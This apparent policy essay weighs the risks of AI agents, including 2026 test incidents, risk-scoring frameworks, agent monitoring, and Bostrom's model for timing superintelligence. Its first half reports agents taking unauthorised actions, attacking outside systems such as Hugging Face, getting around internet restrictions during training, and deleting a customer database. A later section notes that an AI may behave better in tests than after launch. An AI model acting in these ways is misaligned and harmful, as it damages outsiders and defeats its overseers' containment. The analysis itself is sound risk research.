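Britain's AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In other tests, it gave models a simulated network and switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

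During tests, agents from two leading companies have attacked outsiders, so this kind of harm is no longer purely hypothetical. A developer planning a similar test has a specific reason to expect trouble, which is much stronger than the argument that something could go wrong.

The incidents don't show how often an agent fails in ordinary use. The 1,200 agents were in the same test and communicated with each other, so the attack that 700 of them joined is closer to one failure than to 700. The share that joined, 58%, is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an agent will join an attack. To turn Anthropic's three breaches into a rate, an analyst would need the number of test runs in which a model could have reached an outside system, and the rate would still apply only to misconfigured hacking tests.

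AISI's 10 in 122 is a proper rate of about 8%, though sampling error alone means the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 15%. The figure applies to the models, tasks and safeguards in those runs. An agent that files invoices may never face a situation like the ones tested, or it may face situations the testers didn't think of. "Unsanctioned" can cover trivial or serious acts. Such figures also go out of date quickly. In the Astra results, the newer model's rate was more than four times the older one's.

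Agents have caused harm in ordinary use too. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) mentions a coding agent from Replit that deleted a customer's database and a web-browsing agent from Perplexity that exposed private data. These cases are closer to what most companies would use an agent for. But to estimate how often such agents cause harm, an analyst would also need to know how many tasks they complete without trouble and how many failures never reach the news.

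The usual performance tests for AI agents don't measure how much harm a mistake does. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reviews many of these tests. One of them, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that makes 99 perfect choices and one misuse scores (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98, whether the misuse opened the wrong file or deleted a database.

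### What the incidents mean for the two arguments

The incidents support Mitchell and colleagues' warning that agents can act outside the limits people set, but they don't show that the danger begins at the last of the five levels. A multi-step agent with approved tools can also do serious damage if one of those tools deletes files or sends money.

AI agents that act on real computer systems are harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which says that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the harm reached an outside company before any customer had used those agents for that work. Requiring a system to pass tests before deployment doesn't prevent such harm if the test environment isn't secure.

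Kapoor and Narayanan have since argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. This is a reasonable objection to banning a model because criminals might misuse it. It is a much weaker objection to a rule on how developers must contain agents during tests, provided that legislators pass the rule in the normal way, because the harm has already happened and the developers were running the agents themselves.

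Kapoor and Narayanan also favour resilience because it doesn't impose costs on AI companies. But then someone else has to pay. They acknowledge that schools, hospitals and small government agencies often have weak computer security. These institutions would have to defend themselves against agents they never chose to use. Criminals attack them too, so they need better defences anyway. That is a good reason to spend public money on resilience, but it doesn't excuse developers from containing their own agents.

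### More code, but fewer finished products

The benefits of agents are easier to measure in programming than in most other work, because computers record each change to a program. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

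If a company earns its money from releases, counting 180% as the benefit would overstate the gain sixfold. Even the 30% gain in releases may be too high a figure if nobody downloads the extra software. Much of the difference between the two figures probably comes from the work people still have to do, such as deciding what to build, checking the code and fixing what doesn't work. An agent that writes code faster can leave them with more to check.

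Extra code can also contain extra flaws. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites a study in which about 40% of the programs that GitHub's Copilot wrote for security-related tasks had vulnerabilities. In another study it cites, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed their code was more secure. Both studies used much weaker models than today's, so the rates may have changed. The second result is still a reason not to measure an agent's benefits by asking users how much it helped.

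McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* shows a similar gap between use and results. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Widespread adoption is therefore poor evidence of a large benefit, though the flat profit figure doesn't show that agents are useless. Companies may need time to reorganise, as factories did with electricity, and some of the gains may go to customers or to employees who finish earlier.

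RAND points out that the value of AI will depend on how much its benefits exceed the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. For agents, neither the benefits nor the harm are well known. A company can still measure both for a single task by recording how long the work takes with and without the agent, including the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's work.

### Pauses and a shelved model

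Developers responded to the incidents with precautions that were unusually disruptive to their own work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI took a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

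On September 20, about three weeks after OpenAI started the large run, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India presents the September incident as the trigger for the pause (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026), whereas the Associated Press links it to the probing of government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

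At the end of the month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

Like Anthropic's postponement of its next model, these decisions show that companies can stop despite competition. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that companies will withdraw a system that behaves badly in tests. But a pause reduces risk only if developers fix something during it, and the September incident suggests that the summer's repairs were incomplete. "Confident" is a vague condition for resuming. A stronger one would state, for example, how many times a separate team must try and fail to make an agent leave its test environment.

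Shelving a model protects its future customers, but the breaches happened before release. If OpenAI keeps using GPT-6.1 Astra internally with the same access to tools, much of the danger to outsiders remains. Safeguards on training and testing matter most for protecting outsiders.

Companies that use AI agents can limit the harm from mistakes by withholding permissions an agent doesn't need, keeping backups it can't reach, and requiring approval before it does anything that can't be undone. They can also prepare for one agent's mistakes to spread to others. *Recursive Governance* (Advaith Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that when an agent fails a safety test, the company's software should automatically block every agent that relies on its output. In the paper's simulation of 17 agents at a bank, when an agent that executes trades failed, the software blocked the six agents that depended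 on it and left the other ten running.

The simulation also shows how easily monitoring can go wrong. Its monitor was meant to detect when an agent's reasoning drifts away from the pattern in its safety tests. With a common way of setting the alarm threshold, the monitor flagged about 90% of the high-risk agents that were behaving normally, instead of the intended 5%. The threshold didn't allow for the greater random variation in small samples of recent behaviour. Staff who saw that many false alarms would soon start ignoring them.

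### Scoring agents by risk

Several researchers have tried to make these decisions more systematic with risk scores. *Recursive Governance* ranks an agent's potential impact *I* from 1 to 10 and its autonomy *A* from 1 to 5. It also adds up points *T* for the agent's tools, from 0.5 for one that only reads internal data to 5 for one that takes irreversible actions, up to a maximum of 20. The risk score is

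*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

An agent with a score of 28.5 or more goes into the strictest tier, and one below 15.2 goes into the lightest.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox explained in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) why multiplying a likelihood rank by an impact rank can give the smaller of two risks the higher score. Ranks show which impact is greater, but not by how much. When an analyst multiplies them, an impact of 8 counts as twice an impact of 4, even if the actual harm is a thousand times as great.

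Suppose a bank has two agents, each with two irreversible tools, so *T* = 10. One makes large transfers. It has an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 2 because staff have some time to intervene. The other issues small refunds on its own, with an impact of 4 and an autonomy of 5. The figures are invented.

| | Large transfers | Small refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6 × 18 + 4 = 14.8 | 0.6 × 20 + 4 = 16 |
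| Tier | Lightest | Middle |
| Harmful errors that nobody catches | 1 in ten years | 20 a year |
| Loss per error | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $1 million | $200,000 |

The transfer agent has five times the expected loss but gets the lighter tier, where the bank would only have to check the overall pattern of its outputs. Cox warned that the problem is worst when more severe harms tend to be less frequent. That is likely with agents, because sensible managers supervise the most dangerous ones most closely. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's invented bank, the agents with the greatest impact are also the most autonomous, so the simulation hardly tests this objection.

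The formula also handles irreversible actions poorly. An agent whose actions staff review only once a day has an autonomy of 3. Even with the maximum impact of 10, its score can't exceed 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, which is too low for the strictest tier, although a daily review may come too late to recover a transfer. Tool points are capped so that an agent with dozens of harmless tools doesn't look dangerous, but as a result, 60 tools for reading internal data and four for making irreversible payments each get the maximum of 20.

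AURA uses a weighted average instead. The user or a language model scores an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, and the software combines these into a score from 0 to 100. In Satta Chiris and Mishra's example thresholds, the software approves actions below 30 automatically and refers those above 60 to a person. If an action scores 1 for irreversibility and 0.2 on nine other equally weighted dimensions, its average is 0.28, so it scores 28 and goes ahead without review.

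Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this problem, so they also measure how unevenly the risk is spread. The action in the example gets 48 out of 100 on that measure, and they recommend a targeted review when a low average hides a high score. A company that copies only the thresholds would miss the high score. Letting a language model do the scoring adds another weakness, because the model may overlook the same dangers as the agent it judges.

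Liu and colleagues rate agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and how many people a failure could affect. The highest score sets the risk tier, so low scores elsewhere can't hide a serious danger. A single 3 makes an agent high risk, and a single 2 is enough for medium risk. They also calculate an average, but it never changes the tier because any average above 1 requires at least one 2 or 3.

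This rule is safer but crude. Long-term memory scores a 3, so a research assistant that only reads public documents and remembers its users' preferences is put in the same tier as an agent that makes irreversible payments. If most useful agents are rated high risk, the tiers don't help a company decide where to send its few reviewers.

None of the three scores includes the agent's benefits or the harm that would occur without it, so they aren't enough to decide whether to use the agent. They can help a company list its agents and decide which to examine first. For the examination, rough ranges for the number of errors and the harm from each are more useful than ranks, because the company can later compare them with what happened.

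### The same agent in two jobs

In an invented example, a company is considering using one agent to sort customers' emails and pay suppliers. The agent would handle 10,000 emails and 10,000 payments a year and save $4 of staff time on each. Staff can correct a wrongly sorted email for $20. A wrong payment costs $50,000 on average, and the company can't get the money back. For simplicity, we assume the staff who do the work now make almost no mistakes.

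The agent is worth using if its error rate is below the saving per task divided by the cost of an error. That threshold is $4/$20, or 1 in 5, for emails and $4/$50,000, or 1 in 12,500, for payments. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company holds each payment for a day, at a cost of $1, and staff catch 95% of the wrong ones in that time.

| | Emails | Payments | Payments held for a day |
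|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worthwhile error rate | 1 in 5 | 1 in 12,500 | About 1 in 830 |
| Tests without an error needed for 95% confidence | 14 | About 37,500 | About 2,500 |
| Yearly result if the error rate is 1% | $38,000 gain | $4.96 million loss | $220,000 loss |

The company could approve the agent for emails after an afternoon of testing. It would need to test the agent on years of payments to show that it could safely make them without a hold. The hold makes most errors reversible and reduces the necessary testing by a factor of 15, but an agent with a 1% error rate would still be much too unreliable to make payments. As at the pharmacy, these tests don't cover deliberate fraud.

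Suppose the company has nine uses like the emails and one like the payments without a hold, all with a 1% error rate. It would lose about $4.6 million a year if it approved agents for all ten, and give up $342,000 if it rejected them for all ten. It does best by deciding on each use separately, which a general judgment that agents are safe or too dangerous would not lead it to do.

The word "agent" covers systems too different for a single verdict. Lassiter and Bent point out that people use it for systems that call a tool, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, and systems that change their behaviour over time. A precise definition of the software wouldn't be enough either, because the two jobs in the example use the same agent but differ in what it can access and whether anyone can undo its mistakes.

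A useful verdict therefore specifies the model version, the job, the agent's permissions and the checks on it. The company might approve the agent to sort emails with no access to payments, and separately to prepare payments that a clerk must release. The first approval no longer applies if someone later gives the email agent a tool for issuing refunds, or if the developer replaces the model.

The company's own profit is also the wrong measure when an agent can reach other people's systems. If an agent makes a wrong payment, the loss falls on the company that chose to use it, whereas Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test. An agent that could attack outsiders needs strict containment even if its developer would gain more from the test than it would pay in damages.

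## Whether and when to build superintelligence

A company can test an AI agent, limit its permissions and switch it off. It might not be able to do any of these reliably with superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. There are no past cases to estimate the risk from, the harm could be human extinction, and the benefits could exceed those of any earlier technology. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes an explicit risk-benefit case that takes these possible harms and benefits into account.

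### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, to which some critics compare it. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it he will probably die within months, and if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. Forgoing superintelligence also has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

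Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

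(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general formula uses yearly death rates, *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. At a constant death rate *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better when (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀, or

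*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%.

### What a delay buys and what it costs

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk of a launch by a constant percentage each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. If the risk today is *p*₀ and it falls at a continuous rate *r*, the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). The expected remaining years of life are

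*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive by the chance of success and by the 1,400 years that success would bring. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk is already below *p**, waiting loses more than it gains. The table shows the results when the risk today is 50%.

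| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting one year cuts it from 50% to 49.5%. The chance of success rises from 50% to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%, but about 2.5% of people die in that year. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because the risk is soon so low that waiting longer gains little. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest waits. At 10% a year, about 21% of the people now alive would die during the 9.4-year wait, but the rest would have an 81% chance of a successful launch. Someone alive today would then have a 64% chance of living to see a success, compared with 50% if the launch were immediate.

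### How much the answer moves

The 97% limit is based on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3% a year, so that later years count for less. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The limit for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to about 44%.

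The next table shows how Bostrom's best delay changes as he adds assumptions one at a time, again for a risk of 50% today.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | No delay | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year is worth less than the one before | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

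The last row allows for people who don't like to gamble with their lives. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

When safety research is slow, the best time to launch superintelligence ranges from now to a generation from now, depending on assumptions that no experiment can settle. When research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the range is much narrower. Bostrom advises readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers.

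Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Researchers may learn much more once they can study a system that is ready to launch, so he models progress as very rapid for a few weeks or months at that point, fast for about a year after that, and much slower later. In many of these cases the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

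In another version, nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or somewhere between. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals the current risk. Launching soon if the system keeps passing, and later if it keeps failing, is then better than fixing a date in advance. But this assumes that the system doesn't behave better in tests than it would after the launch, which is doubtful for an AI that can recognise a test.

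### If future generations count

Bostrom's models count only people alive today, so extinction counts as eight billion deaths, with nothing added for people who might have lived later. He says he has left future generations for another paper, and notes that he showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for them if it made extinction less likely.

The restriction greatly changes the best delay. Suppose the risk from launching today is 20%, safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year. In Bostrom's first timing model, the best delay is eight months, and the risk at launch is about 19%. If the aim is instead to maximize humanity's chance of survival, the best delay is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is below 1%.

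People can favour a longer delay without putting future generations first. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the same example, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of using the restriction to one moral view as a "deniability clause" that lets him publish an argument for rushing ahead and, when people object, say he was only working out what that view implies. Bostrom replied to similar complaints on LessWrong that he wouldn't endorse the view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that studying complicated questions one part at a time helps. He also argued that governments spend far more on their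 present citizens than on people in the distant future.

It is normal for a philosopher to work out what a moral view implies, and many people do care most about those already alive. But someone can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. Bostrom also calls his surgery analogy *the* appropriate one, without adding that it holds only if future generations don't count. The analogy has this limit because a patient's death in surgery doesn't kill his children or prevent their descendants from being born.

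Another LessWrong commenter compares two plans. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years. The second is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The expected years of life are the same, and almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. Yet anyone who cares about the future should apparently think the first is worse, because only the second is certain to leave people to carry on the species.

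Bostrom answered that the 97% limit shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people in a lottery differently from allowing a technology to develop, and that the second plan has very unequal results. These replies are fair, but they also show that a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

### What people want and who decides

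Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that people want things that counting life-years leaves out, such as a happy life for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Häggström similarly thinks that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, let alone a 95% chance. He is guessing without survey data, but Bostrom also has no survey showing that people would accept his gamble.

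Bostrom expects people's concern for their relatives roughly to cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier launch to save their parents. This leaves out concern for descendants not yet born. He left the interests of later generations for a future paper, along with the wish that the world not end.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the first timing model, when the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about four years for someone who expects to live another 60. For someone with eight years left, an immediate launch is best even at a risk of 50%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would make the best date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

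But a patient decides about his own operation, while anyone who launches superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Häggström therefore wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, as he admits that requiring it from every person would amount to a ban. Bostrom told his forum critics that someone can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He is right, and voters would need such an analysis, but his reply doesn't address Häggström's complaint about a company that launches without asking.

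### What success and delay would bring

The 1,400-year life expectancy depends on everyone getting the treatment. One commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the limit on acceptable risk would drop from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. But access doesn't have to be universal for the limit to stay high. If a tenth of the population lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, the limit would still be 77%.

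Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom leaves out outcomes worse than death. If the people who control a superintelligence used it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, those extra centuries of life would count as a loss. Lowering *q*₁ in the general formula wouldn't capture this, because the formula assumes that life after the launch is worth living. An analyst would need a separate probability for such an outcome and a measure of how bad it would be.

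Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. If people could already expect to live another 200 years, far fewer would die while waiting, and the best delay in the example with a 20% risk would be about 16 years instead of eight months. Bostrom includes cases like this, but a commenter complained that he never estimates how likely they are. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but he thinks progress has been slow. He also thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he counts this as another reason to pause late rather than early.

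In most of Bostrom's models, the only benefit of waiting is progress on safety. Several commenters objected that people could also use less capable AI in the meantime to improve medicine, government and their own judgment. But Bostrom warns that nearly superintelligent systems could make the wait more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. Which effect is larger would depend on which systems people used during the delay.

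### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who can run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance of causing extinction each year. The planner has to decide when to stop. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

An example with simple numbers shows why. Suppose the AI raises income *c* by a rate *g* of 10% a year and has an extinction risk *δ* of 1% a year. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as the benefit of the extra income exceeds the expected loss of everything people have:

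*g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) > *δ* × *u*(*c*)

Here *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at income *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the value of one more unit of income. Let income today be 1, and compare two assumptions about *u* that give the same value to life and to a little extra income today.

| Value of a year of life | When to stop | Income by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln *c* | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
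| 7 − 1/*c* | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

In the first row, each doubling of income adds the same amount of value. In the second, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even unlimited wealth could raise the value of a year from 6 to at most 7. Someone who holds the second view would risk extinction for unlimited wealth only if the chance of extinction were below 1 in 7.

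Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces deaths, because extra years of life don't lose value in the same way as extra income. If success doubled everyone's lifespan at today's income, and people valued each year equally, they would accept a risk of up to 50%. In both Jones's model and Bostrom's, a large gain in lifespan therefore supports taking a large risk, while a forecast that AI will only make people rich would support a much smaller one.

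### When people claim that disaster is likely

Bostrom is partly responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI. Someone might dismiss their book as another warning that something could go wrong. But they claim that extinction is the almost certain result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they give reasons:

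1. Developers don't design an AI's goals. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers whose meaning they don't understand.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and the goals it produces can differ from the ones the developers wanted. Evolution selected people for having offspring, and they invented contraception.
3. A superintelligence with different goals would have uses for the resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it.
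4. Developers couldn't learn from a failure, because the first serious one would kill everyone.

Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, of ordinary causes. This is a good point about the baseline, but it doesn't make a launch any less likely to kill everyone. His model supports a long delay if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger. With a risk of 99% today, the best delay is about 16 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and about 36 years if research cuts it by 1% a year. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, it is best never to launch. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically enhanced researchers would work on the problem.

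An effective reply must therefore show that one of the four steps is wrong or much less certain than they think. Amodei tries to do this in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Häggström quotes. He argues that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often a neat story about AI turns out to be wrong, and how hard it is to predict an AI's behaviour from first principles. Häggström answers that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that makes disaster unlikely, he should explain what it is.

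Amodei's experience is a good reason to doubt that anyone can be 99% sure of the outcome. But unpredictable behaviour is also what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone who halved the 99% estimate for this reason would still put the risk at about 50%. At that level, the best delay is more than nine years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

The 2026 incidents are some evidence for the second step, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone intending it, apparently to find out how a test was scored. The incidents are much weaker evidence for the third step, because the agents didn't try to harm people and their developers could still shut them down.

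### What more time would have to achieve

Several proposals in 2026, including the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, called for slower development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a delay to 2040. Any such proposal depends on the claim that people would use the added time to make a launch safer.

Bostrom's first timing model shows how large the improvement would have to be. If companies delayed the launch of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, about 22% of the people alive in 2030 would die in the meantime under the model's assumptions.

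| Risk of a launch in 2030 | Risk in 2040 at which the delay breaks even, counting only existing people |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 37% |
| 21% or less | None, because even a safe launch would come too late |

Researchers would have to cut the risk by about 3% a year to bring it from 50% to 37%, which seems modest if they can use the most advanced systems. If the risk in 2030 were 20%, someone who counted only life-years could not support the delay, no matter how much it reduced the risk. Someone who wanted above all to prevent extinction could support it even if it cut the risk only from 20% to 19%, as long as the chance of extinction from other causes was no more than 0.1% a year. People who disagree about the 2040 proposal may therefore agree about how much safer AI would become.

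In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally. The other two steps would provide the delay, and evaluators could make it more useful by finding faults that a company had missed or preferred to ignore.

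The risks of a delay depend on how it is arranged. Bostrom thinks the least risky kind is for the leading company to spend its lead time on extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. At present, this would give the company only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but it might exempt military projects or keep the pause going after it stopped being useful. An international ban could become permanent if governments enforced it everywhere, and could drive development into secret programmes if they didn't. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

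A critic on LessWrong objected that most of the dangers on Bostrom's list are ways for a pause to fail, not reasons to oppose one that works. That is correct, but governments can't choose a pause that is certain to work. If rivals kept developing AI in secret, the ten years could pass without making a launch any safer. Supporters of a delay should therefore estimate the risk at its start and end, explain what research would reduce that risk, and say how they would detect cheating by other developers.
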